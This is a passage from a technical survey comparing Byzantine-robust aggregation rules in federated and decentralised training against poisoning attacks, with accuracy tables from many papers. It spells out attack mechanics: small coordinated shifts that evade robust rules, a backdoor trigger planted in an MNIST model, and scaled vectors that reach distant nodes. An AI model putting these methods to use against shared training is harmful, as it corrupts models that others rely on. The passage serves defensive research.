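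In a CIFAR-10 test with z = 1 and 51 nodes, a fifth of them Byzantine, the attack did the most damage to the aggregation rules meant to resist it. Without an attack, the model reached 59.6% accuracy. The trimmed mean in this test averages the values nearest the median. Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of vectors, then applies that trimmed mean to them.

| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Resulting accuracy |
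| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 28% | about 43% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | about 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | about 29% |
| Krum | 66% | about 20% |

Krum's result is consistent with it returning the false vector in nearly every round. At z = 1, a false vector is about as far from an honest vector as two honest vectors are from each other, and its copies add nothing to its score. With ten Byzantine nodes among 51, a false vector scores about 60D² and an honest one about 78D². In a separate test with no defence, Baruch and colleagues shifted every node's parameters by one standard deviation, and accuracy fell to 20.9%, almost exactly Krum's figure. Even with 5% of the nodes Byzantine, Krum lost a third of its accuracy.

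Plain averaging did best because it dilutes the shift. If a fifth of the nodes shift their updates by s, the average moves by 0.2s. Averaging is still a poor defense, since one very large vector ruins it. Baruch and colleagues suggest that an attacker could assign one node to send such a vector in case the server averages.

*A Little Is Enough* and *Fall of Empires* have since become standard tests, often side by side. *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) writes both attacks as the honest average plus a multiple ζ of an attack vector. For *Fall of Empires*, the attack vector is the negated honest average, so ζ = 1.1 gives −0.1 times that average. The same attack may therefore be listed with a strength of 1.1 in one paper and 0.1 in another.

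### Why distance does not measure harm

Suppose the true gradient g has length 1 and honest gradients lie about 3 units from it because the batches are small. The false vector −0.1g is only 1.1 units from g, so it looks more trustworthy than any honest vector. But honest errors point in different directions and largely cancel when the server averages them, while the false vectors all point the same way and do not cancel.

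If Krum returns a different honest gradient in each round, the errors grow with the square root of the number of rounds, so after 100 rounds a parameter has drifted by about ten times the error of one step. A constant shift of the same size would move it by 100 times that error. The inner product is therefore an incomplete measure of harm. The shift in *A Little Is Enough* has the same sign for every parameter, whatever the gradient is. If the gradient's entries are a balanced mix of positive and negative, the shift hardly changes the inner product, and the attack can pass the inner-product test in *Fall of Empires* and still ruin the model.

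Accuracy does not reveal every kind of harm either. Baruch and colleagues also used small shifts to plant a backdoor, a pattern that makes the model give an answer the attacker chose. With 12 Byzantine nodes among 51 and a shift limited to 0.2 standard deviations, an MNIST model trained with the trimmed mean still scored 95.3%, against 96.1% without an attack. It also classified every test image with a bright square in the top left corner as a zero.

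Length and angle are not reliable substitutes for distance. *FedSECA* (Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues, 2024) compared honest and false gradients from a network training on CIFAR-10. Under the *A Little Is Enough* attack, they had similar lengths but pointed in different directions. Cosine similarity, which measures the angle between two vectors, didn't consistently separate honest from false gradients across attacks either. It depends mostly on the largest entries, so an attacker can copy those from honest gradients and corrupt the many small ones.

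The theory now addresses part of this criticism. The robustness coefficient still measures distance. With six Byzantine nodes among 20, even a rule with the lowest possible coefficient, 0.75, is guaranteed to point in the right direction only while the gradient is longer than 0.87 (√0.75) times the spread of the honest gradients. Gaucher and colleagues therefore treat the output of a robust rule as the true gradient plus an error that may remain when the gradient vanishes. They prove that, for suitable losses and few enough Byzantine nodes, training reaches a neighbourhood of the best model, and that the size of this neighbourhood depends on the error. In their MNIST test, one Byzantine node among 41 using the *A Little Is Enough* attack kept the training loss from reaching its minimum.

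### Tests from 2025

Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, trained on CIFAR-10 with ten nodes, three of them Byzantine. Before applying the median or Krum, the server replaced each received vector with the average of its seven nearest vectors, counting itself, a step known as nearest-neighbour mixing. The attackers searched a range of strengths for the one that moved the server's output furthest from the honest average. These are final accuracies for IID data, without momentum and with one local step per round:

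| Rule | No attack | Reversal, c up to 0.1 | Reversal, c up to 100 | *A Little Is Enough* |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 78.3% | 75.1% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Mixing, then median | 78.5% | 72.3% | 77.5% | 10.0% |
| Mixing, then Krum | 78.3% | 72.2% | 77.4% | 10.0% |
| ProDiGy | 78.5% | 77.7% | 77.7% | 77.4% |

The small reversal damaged the median and Krum more than a reversal up to a thousand times larger, and both rules did worse than plain averaging. But they lost only about six points, probably because mixing weakens the attack. If the three false vectors are among every vector's seven nearest, each mixed vector is about (4 − 0.3)/7, or 0.53, times the honest average, which is a smaller step in the right direction.

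Averaging collapsed under *A Little Is Enough* here, although it was the best rule in the 2019 test. Attackers controlling 30% of the nodes could use z up to 2, which moves the average by up to 0.6s, three times as far as in 2019. The search maximised distance, so it may have missed more harmful attacks at smaller distances.

ProDiGy, the defence the paper proposes, gives less weight to vectors that agree too closely. It weights each vector partly by the spread among its closest neighbours, so three identical false vectors have no spread and get no weight. When each Byzantine node instead reversed its own gradient, so that no two false vectors were alike, ProDiGy reached 67.8%, while the rules with mixing reached between 70.7% and 72.3%.

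Zuo, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *H+*, tested the rules without mixing, on 50 nodes and Tiny-ImageNet, a collection with 200 classes in which random guessing scores 0.5%. The nodes held different mixtures of classes, which adds to the honest spread. The small reversal used c = 0.1. The large one sent −3 times the sum of the honest gradients, which is −120 or −90 times their average, depending on the number of honest nodes. The table gives the highest accuracy reached with 20% and 40% of the nodes Byzantine:

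| Rule | Small reversal, 20% | Small reversal, 40% | Large reversal, 20% | Large reversal, 40% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Median | 37.9% | 3.5% | 23.4% | 8.4% |
| Krum | 0.3% | 0.3% | 32.3% | 35.6% |
| Geometric median | 42.6% | 0.3% | 42.8% | 0.3% |

Krum failed completely under the small reversal with only 20% of the nodes Byzantine, but under the large reversal it did as well as under Gaussian noise. The 2019 results showed the same pattern at more than twice the Byzantine fraction. The median did much better at 20% than at 40%, as expected, because its quantile shifts further as the Byzantine fraction grows.

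The H+ defence raised Krum's accuracy under the small reversal to about 54.6% at both fractions. It scores vectors by their similarity to Krum's output, which is a poor reference if Krum has chosen a false vector. But it also lowers the score of very long or very short vectors, including any that are a tenth as long as the honest average. This length penalty may explain much of the gain.

### Voting on signs

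If the size of a false update causes so much trouble, the server could ignore size altogether. Mengoli, Moll and colleagues (2025), in *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote*, studied a method in which each node sends only the sign of each entry of its gradient. The server takes a majority vote for each parameter and moves it by a fixed amount. The worst that a Byzantine node can do is vote for the wrong sign every time. If each honest node has the right sign with probability p, the honest side wins on average as long as the Byzantine fraction is below

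1 − 1/(2p)

This is the same condition as the median's, because the median of an odd number of non-zero values always has the sign of the majority. Solving it for p gives 1/(2(1 − β)), the last column of the quantile table. Voting therefore protects the direction of a parameter's update no better than the median does. It can also make a tiny reversal more harmful. If a false value of −0.02s becomes the median, it moves the parameter by a proportionally small amount, but under voting the parameter takes a full step in the wrong direction.

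Batch size matters here for the same reason as before. Mengoli and colleagues trained on MNIST with 27 nodes. With batches of 64 images, training failed once more than a third of the nodes were Byzantine. With 256 images it failed at 48%, and with 512 it succeeded even at 48%. At that level, 13 nodes are Byzantine, and an attacker that knew every true sign would win the vote on a parameter unless all 14 honest nodes voted correctly. The attackers in the experiment had to estimate the true signs by a vote over their own batches, so on parameters with weak gradients they must sometimes have voted for the right sign by mistake. The experiment used momentum and had only one run per setting.

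The convergence theorem in the same paper assumes a fixed p above one half. But p approaches one half as the gradient vanishes, and the tolerable Byzantine fraction then approaches zero. The theorem also sets the batch size equal to the number of rounds, so a run of 500 rounds needs 500 images per node per round.

Benjamin and colleagues tested their defence, which averages only the gradient values whose sign wins a vote. They trained on CIFAR-10 with five nodes, two of them Byzantine, and scored the models by F1, which combines precision and recall. Under inner product manipulation, the defence scored 0.02 when every vote counted equally, about what a model gets by putting every image in the same class. It scored 0.82 when the votes were weighted.

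To set the weights, the server compares each pair of nodes over all parameters and records whether their signs agree more often than not. A node's weight is the share of nodes it mostly agrees with minus the share it mostly disagrees with, or zero if the result is negative. Suppose the three honest nodes mostly agree with one another and mostly disagree with the two Byzantine ones. Each node counts as agreeing with itself, so an honest node gets (3 − 2)/5 = 0.2, and a Byzantine node gets (2 − 3)/5, which becomes zero. Honest nodes may be only slightly more likely to agree than disagree on a single parameter, but this tendency is easy to detect over millions of parameters.

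Weighting the votes can't exclude an attacker whose signs mostly match the honest ones. *A Little Is Enough* can be such an attack when z is small, and the defence scored 0.72 against it with or without weighted votes. The resistance came from other steps, mainly discarding the 90% of each node's gradient entries closest to zero. Without this step, the score against the attack fell to 0.02.

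## When honest nodes hold different data

Most of the tests so far gave every honest node a random sample of the same images. Honest gradients then differed only through sampling error, which larger batches reduce. When nodes hold different digits, their gradients point in different directions however large the batches are. Li and colleagues designed RSA (Byzantine-Robust Stochastic Aggregation) for this case. It limits how much any one node can influence the shared model.

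### How RSA works

Under RSA, node i trains its own model xᵢ, and the server keeps a shared model x₀. For each honest node, training tries to minimise

(loss of xᵢ on node i's images) + λ × (sum of |xᵢ − x₀| over all parameters)

The second part is a penalty for disagreeing with the server, and λ is a positive constant. A round with step size α goes as follows:

1. Every node sends its model to the server and receives x₀. A Byzantine node sends any vector it likes.
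2. Each honest node takes a gradient step on its own images and also moves every parameter by αλ towards the server's value.
3. For each parameter, the server moves x₀ up by αλ for every received value above its own, and down by αλ for every received value below.

The server uses only whether a node's value is above or below x₀, so a value of 10,000 has no more effect than one just above x₀. In one test, λ was 0.07 and the step size in round k was 0.001/√k. At those settings, a single node can move a parameter by at most about 0.01 over 5,000 rounds, whatever it sends.

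Each honest model moves towards x₀ until the penalty balances the node's own gradient, so x₀ doesn't simply drift to the models' coordinate-wise median, as it would if they were fixed. Near that balance, a node whose gradient for some parameter is g, with |g| < λ, has a model that is above x₀ in some rounds and below it in others, and its average pull on the server is −g. The pulls therefore add up much as gradients do in a plain average, except that none can exceed λ in size. This lets RSA learn from a node that is the only one holding some digit.

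Li and colleagues proved that the penalty doesn't change the solution if λ is at least as large as every entry of every honest node's gradient at the best shared model. When honest nodes hold different data, their individual gradients stay large even at that model, so λ needs to be larger. The test with different data used a λ of 0.5, while the other tests used 0.1 or less. But a larger λ also gives Byzantine nodes more influence, and the bound on the remaining squared error grows with λ² and with the square of their number.

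The proofs require strong convexity, which neural network losses lack. The tests used softmax regression, which scores each digit by a weighted sum of the pixels and turns the scores into probabilities. Its loss is convex, and adding 0.005 times the sum of the squared parameters made it strongly convex.

### Reversal, noise and copying

In the tests on IID data, four or eight of the 20 nodes were Byzantine. In a plain average, four nodes sending −4 times their own gradients exactly cancel the honest signal, and eight reverse it at full strength. The four nodes also multiply their own sampling errors by four, which makes the sampling noise in the average twice what it would be if all 20 nodes were honest. If the Byzantine nodes instead send Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10,000, the average has an error of about 1,000 in every parameter with four Byzantine nodes and about 1,400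 with eight.

Averaging failed in all four tests. Under the inverse-sign attack, RSA and the geometric median performed similarly, and the coordinate-wise median did slightly worse. Under the Gaussian attack, RSA and the geometric median did better than the coordinate-wise median and Krum.

The reversal attack differed between methods. Under RSA, nodes send models, so a Byzantine node sent −4 times its model. As long as that model resembles the server's, the false values lie across zero from the server's and pull each parameter towards zero at a constant rate. This is milder than pushing the model towards higher loss, so the test gives little evidence of how RSA would handle its worst attack. Li and colleagues also lowered λ from 0.07 to 0.01 when they raised the number of reversing nodes from four to eight, but a real server wouldn't know how many nodes were reversing.

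The test on unlike data gave each pair of nodes a single digit and used a different attack, in which every Byzantine node sent an exact copy of one honest node's message. With four Byzantine nodes, Krum failed, and RSA beat both medians. With eight, Krum and both medians failed, while RSA came close to the 60% accuracy limit set by the missing digits.

Copying defeats Krum because the distance between identical vectors is zero. Eight copies, plus the messages from the copied node and its partner, make up half of the 20 messages. All ten concern the same digit, which is enough to upset the medians. A plain average only gives that digit extra weight. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) turned copying into a standard test called the mimic attack. No filter can recognise the copies by their content, because each could be an honest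 update.

### How the median fails with no attacker

Suppose ten honest nodes each hold images of a different digit and train a softmax regression that still gives every digit a probability of 0.1. For each image, the gradient of the weight from a pixel to a digit's score is the pixel's brightness times (the digit's predicted probability − 1) if the image shows that digit, and the brightness times the predicted probability otherwise. Each digit's score also has a constant term, whose gradient follows the same formula with a brightness of 1. Consider a pixel that has brightness 1 in every image of a seven and 0 in all others.

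| Parameter | Node with the sevens | Each of the other nine | Average | Median |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weight from the pixel to the score for seven | −0.9 | 0 | −0.09 | 0 |
| Weight from the pixel to the score for two | 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Constant term of the score for seven | −0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The average raises the weight from the pixel to class seven and lowers its weight to class two, which is what the model needs to learn. The median leaves both weights unchanged. It lowers all ten constant terms by the same amount, but this doesn't change the probabilities, which depend only on differences between scores. The model therefore learns nothing from this pixel. A trimmed mean that discards one value at each end fails in the same way because it discards the −0.9.

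Karimireddy and colleagues give a simpler example, in which an odd number of nodes each hold +1 or −1, split as evenly as possible. The true mean is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all return whichever value the majority holds. Larger batches don't help, because the disagreement doesn't come from sampling noise.

They measured the effect on MNIST with 20 honest nodes and no attacker. They made each digit rarer than the one before, sorted the images by digit and divided them among the nodes in order. Aggregating with the median gave 80.4% accuracy, against 97.7% on IID data. According to the paper, a model that scores below 90% has learned only the two or three most common digits. The test images must have been unbalanced in the same way, because a model that knew only three digits would score at most 30% if all ten were equally common.

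### Bucketing

Bucketing is their remedy. It makes the vectors more alike before an existing rule combines them:

1. The server shuffles the n received vectors at random.
2. It divides them into buckets of s vectors.
3. It averages the vectors in each bucket.
4. It applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages.

Averaging vectors in buckets of size s reduces the expected squared distance between honest vectors by a factor of s. But the Byzantine fraction can rise by the same factor, since one false vector contaminates its whole bucket. With 20 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and buckets of two, up to four of the ten averages are contaminated.

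The one-digit example shows how large the buckets must be. Suppose there are many nodes, and a fraction p of them send a useful value for some parameter while the rest send zero. A bucket of s vectors contains at least one useful value with probability 1 − (1 − p)ˢ, and the median of the buckets stays at zero unless this probability is above about one half. Buckets of two are enough only if p exceeds 29%. For p = 10%, buckets must hold at least seven vectors, and the median can then tolerate a Byzantine fraction of only about 7%.

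Karimireddy and colleagues used buckets of two. The next table gives their accuracies when nodes hold different data, first for the unbalanced digits with no attacker and then for balanced digits with five of 25 nodes copying an honest one. Centred clipping starts from a guess, measures each node's difference from it, shortens the long differences, and adds the average to the guess. This limits each node's influence much as RSA does.

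| Rule | No attack | No attack, bucketing | Copying | Copying, bucketing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.7% | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 89.9% | 93.3% | 37.3% | 53.2% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 80.4% | 95.6% | 64.3% | 78.6% |
| Geometric median | 82.6% | 97.3% | 78.9% | 91.2% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% | 92.6% |

Bucketing helped the median most on the unbalanced digits, where the common digits filled several nodes each. In the tests without bucketing, plain averaging beat every robust rule except for a tie with centred clipping, but neither test included an attack that exploits averaging's weakness. The theorem covers Krum with buckets of two only when fewer than an eighth of the nodes are Byzantine, so it does not cover the copying test, where a fifth were Byzantine.

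### Nearest-neighbour mixing

Random bucketing can spread Byzantine updates across many buckets. If 17 updates form eight pairs and one single, and four are Byzantine, those four land in different buckets about two thirds of the time, contaminating 44% of the bucket averages. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) replaced the shuffle with nearest-neighbour mixing, the step that preceded the median and Krum in the ProDiGy tests. The server replaces each received vector with the average of the n − b vectors nearest to it, itself included, and then applies an existing rule to the n mixed vectors.

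In the one-digit example with b set to 1, each mixed vector averages nine of the ten gradients. If it includes the node with the sevens, its entry for the useful weight is −0.9/9 = −0.1, close to the true average of −0.09. If most of the mixed vectors include that node, their median is also −0.1. However, one honest gradient may be the farthest from nearly all the others, for instance because it is unusually long, and then almost every mixed vector leaves out that node's digit.

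The experiments used MNIST with 17 nodes, four of them Byzantine, and split the data very unevenly across nodes using a Dirichlet distribution with a = 0.1. Nodes sent momentum vectors. The five attacks were sign-flipping, *A Little Is Enough*, *Fall of Empires*, false labels and copying. Each figure is the highest accuracy a model reached during training, averaged over five runs. Without Byzantine nodes, plain averaging reached 98.0%.

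| Rule | Sign-flipping, rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing | Worst of five attacks, rule alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Krum | 51.2% | 47.5% | 82.4% | 10.2% | 36.1% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 28.0% | 51.0% | 85.1% | 19.5% | 42.8% | 75.2% |
| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 51.0% | 84.8% | 27.5% | 42.8% | 79.0% |
| Geometric median | 57.9% | 91.3% | 86.3% | 57.9% | 39.8% | 75.3% |

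Mixing tripled the median's accuracy under sign-flipping. With the geometric median, bucketing did better than mixing against that attack, but it reached only 39.8% accuracy under *A Little Is Enough*. Allouah and colleagues therefore judge each defence by its accuracy under the attack that harms it most.

The theoretical guarantee is weaker than the experimental results. Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing gives a rule with robustness coefficient κ a new coefficient of at most 8b/(n − b) × (κ + 1). This improves on κ when the Byzantine fraction is small, but once b reaches a ninth of n, the bound exceeds κ and guarantees no improvement. Four Byzantine nodes among 17 is well above that fraction.

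### The error that no rule can remove

Suppose nine nodes hold the digits zero to eight, and a tenth sends gradients unlike any of the others. It may be an honest node with the only nines, or a Byzantine node imitating one with false data. The server receives the same messages either way, so it risks losing the nines if it ignores the node and admitting an attack if it uses the messages.

Karimireddy and colleagues turned this argument into a lower bound. Let δ be the Byzantine fraction and ζ² the mean squared distance of the honest nodes' full gradients from their average. For any training method, there are cases in which the squared length of the average honest gradient is at least a constant times δζ² at the end of training, no matter how many rounds are run. Both bucketing and mixing can match this bound up to a constant, so they cannot be improved much in the worst case. If ζ doubles,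 the length of the remaining gradient can double too.

The same paper describes an exception for models with enough parameters to fit every node's data at once. All honest gradients then reach zero at the same point, so an attacker can no longer hide among them near the end of training. The theorem requires the honest gradients' mean squared distance from their average to be at most B² times the average's squared length. B² must be below 1/(60cδ), where c measures the quality of the aggregation rule and δ is the Byzantine fraction. Ten perpendicular gradients of equal length, roughly what ten nodes holding one digit each would produce early in training, give B² = 9. With c = 1, the theorem would then require a Byzantine fraction below 1 in 540.

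### Learning the weights

Mixing treats all nodes alike, and most filters give equal weight to every node they keep. Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, instead train the weights along with the model. In their method, FedLAW, the weights add up to 1, none exceeds a cap t, and at most s of them are above zero. A round has five steps:

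1. The server sends out the model, and the nodes return gradients.
2. The server takes a trial step with the current weights and sends out the trial model.
3. The nodes return their losses and gradients for the trial model.
4. The server raises a node's weight if its first gradient agrees in direction with the weighted gradient at the trial model, and lowers it in proportion to the node's reported loss. It then keeps the s largest weights and adjusts them to fit the limits.
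5. The server goes back to the original model and takes the real step with the new weights.

Loss alone would be a poor guide on unlike data, since a sound model can score badly on digits it has rarely seen.

The tests used 200 nodes in ten groups of 20, one group per class. Each image went to the group for its own class with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one of the other nine. Byzantine nodes filled whole groups, so 80 Byzantine nodes (40% of all nodes) held about 93% of the images of four classes. In the inverse-gradient attack, each Byzantine node sent the negative of its own gradient without enlarging it.

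On IID data, this attack would leave the average at 0.2g, still pointing downhill. Here, the average lowers the loss on six classes and raises it on the other four. With only 10% of the nodes Byzantine, accuracy under averaging fell to 10.0% on MNIST, although on IID data those nodes would have to multiply the gradient by −9 to cancel it. With a milder split, in which each image went to its own group with probability 0.6, averaging reached 84.2% with one Byzantine group and 74.1% with two, roughly as much as losing one and two digits would lower accuracy.

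These are accuracies for the stronger split with 40% of the nodes Byzantine, averaged over five runs:

| Data and attack | FedLAW | Bulyan | Krum | Coordinate-wise median | Plain average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST, inverse gradient | 87.4% | 83.8% | 61.9% | 52.1% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10, inverse gradient | 59.4% | 56.2% | 17.0% | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| MNIST, *A Little Is Enough* | 70.1% | 21.2% | 11.6% | 56.0% | 84.2% |
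| CIFAR-10, *A Little Is Enough* | 28.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 10.0% | 33.0% |
| MNIST, false labels | 87.5% | 87.5% | 75.6% | 72.8% | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10, false labels | 58.9% | 53.6% | 16.0% | 44.9% | 41.2% |

A model that could classify only the six digits held mostly by honest nodes would score about 60% on MNIST. The median and Krum finished near that level under the inverse-gradient attack. FedLAW must have learned to classify many images of the other four digits, although the honest nodes held only about 370 training images of each.

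Choosing the right nodes probably mattered more than adjusting the weights among them. With s = 120 and t = 1/110, the settings for 40% Byzantine nodes, no weight could exceed an equal share of 1/120 by more than about 9%. FedLAW gave almost no weight to about 90% of the Byzantine nodes on MNIST and to nearly all of them on CIFAR-10.

Parsa and colleagues set FedLAW's s from the true number of Byzantine nodes, which a real server might not know. When that number is unknown, they suggest an upper bound or a gradual reduction. To save communication, they updated the weights only in the first 20 rounds, so a node that behaved honestly until then could attack later and keep its weight. To counter such late attacks, they propose refreshing the weights periodically. Under *A Little Is Enough*, FedLAW did worse than plain averaging on both datasets.

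### False labels and the case for averaging

Averaging can also outperform robust rules when the attackers only change labels. *Mean Aggregator Is More Robust than Robust Aggregators Under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and Ling, 2024) studies nodes that hold mislabelled images but otherwise follow the procedure. Let δ be the fraction of such nodes, A the largest distance of a poisoned gradient from the honest average, and ξ the largest distance of an honest gradient from that average. The error of the plain average is at most δA. The error of a robust rule is guaranteed to be at most ρξ, where ρ depends on the rule and is at least the smaller of δ/(1 − 2δ) and 1.

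With a tenth of the nodes poisoned, the guarantees are 0.1A for averaging and at best 0.125ξ for a robust rule. On IID data, ξ is close to zero, so the robust rule has the better guarantee. When every node holds a different digit, honest gradients lie about as far from their average as poisoned ones do, so A and ξ are similar and averaging has the better guarantee.

The experiments used ten nodes, one of them poisoned, and compared averaging with the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two other defences. With one class per node, averaging did best on MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the trimmed mean failed on the neural networks. All methods did worse than training without an attack, partly because the poisoned node held all the images of its class. With a milder split on MNIST, other defences matched or beat averaging.

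A longer version by Peng, Li and colleagues (2024) extends the proofs from full gradients to random samples and momentum. *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2026) finds that robust rules don't consistently beat a weighted average in decentralised training either.

Averaging's advantage has limits even against false labels. In the FedLAW tests, averaging and the median tied at about 88% accuracy when 10% of the nodes mislabelled MNIST digits. At 40%, the median led by almost 17 points. These conditions differed from those of Peng and colleagues because several nodes shared each digit and the poisoned nodes made up whole groups.

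The result doesn't extend to arbitrary messages because it holds only if A is bounded. In softmax regression, a label affects the gradient only through the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, no labelling of 28-by-28 images can produce a gradient longer than about 40, ignoring the bias terms. A Gaussian vector with σ = 10,000 for the 7,840 weights has a length of about 885,000, and an attacker can make it longer.

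Limiting gradient length isn't sufficient either. In the FedLAW tests, reversed gradients were no larger than the nodes' own gradients, yet accuracy with averaging on MNIST fell to 10.0% when 10% of the nodes sent them, compared with 88.1% when the same number of nodes mislabelled their data. A mislabelling node's gradient shrinks as the model approaches the particular wrong answer that node is training it to give, whereas a reversing node increases the loss on its images and its gradient doesn't shrink as the model gets worse.

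## Scoring a network by its worst honest node

Nearly all the tests so far had a server, so each run produced one model and one accuracy. Without a server, an attack can ruin some honest nodes' models but not others. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, tested every honest node's model and reported only the lowest accuracy, called the worst-node accuracy. They used it to judge UBAR (Uniform Byzantine-resilient Aggregation Rule), a defence meant to give every honest node a working model.

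### How far one false model travels

In their version of decentralised training, node i replaces its model xᵢ in each round with

αxᵢ + (1 − α)R − ηgᵢ

α is the weight the node gives its own model, R is the vector the aggregation rule computes from the neighbours' models, and η is the learning rate. The node computes the gradient gᵢ from its old model and a random batch of its images. Under plain averaging, R is the mean of the neighbours' models and α is 1/(neighbours + 1), so the node gives its own model the same weight as each neighbour's.

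Guo and colleagues proved that under plain averaging, a single Byzantine node can add any vector v to the model of any honest node it can reach through a chain of links. To do this, it adds a scaled copy of v to its honest model and sends the result. The scaling factor is the product of (number of neighbours + 1) over all the nodes on the shortest path, including the target.

Suppose the target is two links away, and both it and the node in between have 12 neighbours. The multiplier is 13 × 13 = 169. The node in between averages 13 models, one of which is shifted by 169v, so its model shifts by 13v. In the next round the target averages 13 models, including the one shifted by 13v, so its model shifts by v. Gradient steps don't affect this calculation, because each node on the path computes its gradient before the shift reaches it.

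The proof assumes there is only one shortest path. In a random network of 30 nodes where each pair has a 40% chance of a link, two unlinked nodes share between four and five neighbours on average. Each shared neighbour passes on the shift, so 169v would overshoot and the attacker could send less.

The attacker also can't confine the damage to its target. In the example, the attacker's 12 neighbours each shift by 13v, far more than the target does. If the network has 31 nodes with 12 neighbours each, averaging preserves the sum of all the models. The shifts from this one false message then spread until every model has moved by about 5v, unless gradient steps reverse the change.

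### Negated models and negated gradients

In the paper's bit-flip attack, a Byzantine node reverses the sign of every parameter in its model and sends the result. Suppose 4 of a node's 12 neighbours do this while all honest models are close to x. The neighbours' average is

(8x − 4x)/12 = x/3

With α = 0.5, the node's new model before the gradient step is x/2 + x/6, or two thirds of x. Without gradient steps, less than 2% of x would remain after ten rounds.

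If the nodes had exchanged gradients, 4 negated gradients out of 12 would have reduced the average gradient from g to g/3. This would slow learning, but the model would keep what it had already learned. Negated models instead remove a third of the model in every round, even when training is otherwise complete.

The attack has the same effect as adding a penalty on large parameters to the loss. At a learning rate of 0.05, shrinking the parameters by a third each round corresponds to a penalty of 3.3 times the sum of their squares. The penalty that Li and colleagues added to make their loss strongly convex was over 600 times weaker. The equivalent penalty grows as the learning rate falls, because the gradient steps get smaller while the attack still shrinks the parameters by a third.

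Shrinking a softmax regression's parameters by a third doesn't change its predictions by itself, since multiplying every score by two thirds doesn't change which is highest. Neural networks are more vulnerable. In a three-layer network without bias terms, shrinking every layer's weights by a third multiplies the scores by about 0.30 and the gradients by roughly 0.44, so the updates that should restore the model also get smaller.

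A larger factor can cancel the neighbours' contribution completely. In *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Stochastic Optimization with Stochastic Gradient Noise-Independent Learning Error*, Peng, Li and Ling (2023) had 20 of 100 nodes send −4 times their models. At this factor, as with gradients, a fifth of a node's neighbours exactly cancel the other four fifths. Plain averaging failed in that test.

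The *decentralised median* sets R to the coordinate-wise median of the neighbours' models. With 8 honest models near x and 4 Byzantine models near −x, the median stays among the honest values, so the attack has little effect. But if 7 of the 12 neighbours are Byzantine, the median is close to −x. The node then averages its own model with the median at equal weight, giving x/2 − x/2, so its model drops to about zero in one round.

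### UBAR's two checks

UBAR compares each neighbour's model with the node's own. A round goes as follows:

1. The node measures the distance from its own model to each neighbour's and keeps the closest ones. The share it keeps, ρ, is the assumed share of honest neighbours.
2. It computes the loss of each remaining model on the batch of its own training images that it uses for its gradient.
3. It averages the models whose loss is no higher than its own. If there are none, it takes the remaining model with the lowest loss.
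4. It combines the result with its own model and takes its gradient step.

Because each node uses its own model as the reference, UBAR doesn't need an honest majority among the neighbours. The distance check normally removes both simple attacks, since the distance between a model x and its negation is twice the length of x, and a large Gaussian vector is far from every model. The check also saves computation because the node computes fewer losses.

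The loss check helps when distance doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones. If an earlier attack has reduced a node's model to zero, a trained model x and its negation −x are equally far from it. The zero model gives every class the same probability, so x should have a lower loss than the zero model, and −x a higher one. The node can then recover by moving halfway to x.

On IID data, the loss check also tends to bring the nodes' accuracies closer together. A weak node averages the models of most of its neighbours because they do better than it does, while a strong node has few neighbours that qualify. This should raise the lowest accuracy in particular, so worst-node accuracy suits UBAR well.

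An attacker can change UBAR's reference model, although Guo and colleagues argue that this is impossible. Half of the reference model comes from the neighbours in every round, so a false model that passes both checks alters it. *Basil*, which arranges the nodes in a ring, also chooses models by their loss on local data. *FedSharp* explains how an attacker can exploit such a choice when links are noisy. The attacker averages the honest models, makes a large change to one parameter and sends the result. Averaging removes much of the noise, so this model can have a lower loss than any honest one.

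A node must also know ρ. If it doesn't, Guo and colleagues suggest assuming only one neighbour is honest. The node then considers only the closest model and loses most of the benefit of cooperation.

### The tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The attack tests used 30 honest nodes and a connection ratio of 0.4, so each pair of nodes had a 40% chance of a link. Byzantine nodes made up 10%, 30% or 50% of the whole network, which is about 3, 13 or 30 nodes. All nodes drew IID data and trained a small image-recognition model with batches of 256 images. Every defence used α = 0.5, and UBAR used ρ = 0.4.

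Guo and colleagues compared UBAR with the decentralised median, BRIDGE (a decentralised trimmed mean), and versions of Krum and Bulyan that work on the neighbours' models. They also compared all five with plain averaging in a network without Byzantine nodes.

The Gaussian attack replaced models with pure noise, but the paper doesn't give its variance. For the Mhamdi attack, named after a co-author of the 2018 paper that introduced it, Byzantine nodes read the honest models and design a harmful one that is hard to distinguish from them. The results are curves of worst-node accuracy, which the paper describes as follows:

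| Rule | Gaussian noise | Negated models | Mhamdi attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decentralised median | No uniform convergence on CIFAR-10 | Failed at 0.3 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.5 | Failed from 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.5 |
| BRIDGE | No uniform convergence on CIFAR-10 | Poor on both datasets, failed at 0.5 | Failed from 0.1 on CIFAR-10, and at 0.5 |
| Krum | Failed at 0.5 | Failed at 0.5 | Failed at 0.5 |
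| Bulyan | No uniform convergence on CIFAR-10 | Failed at 0.3 on MNIST, and at 0.5 | Failed at 0.5 |
| UBAR | Held | Held | Held |

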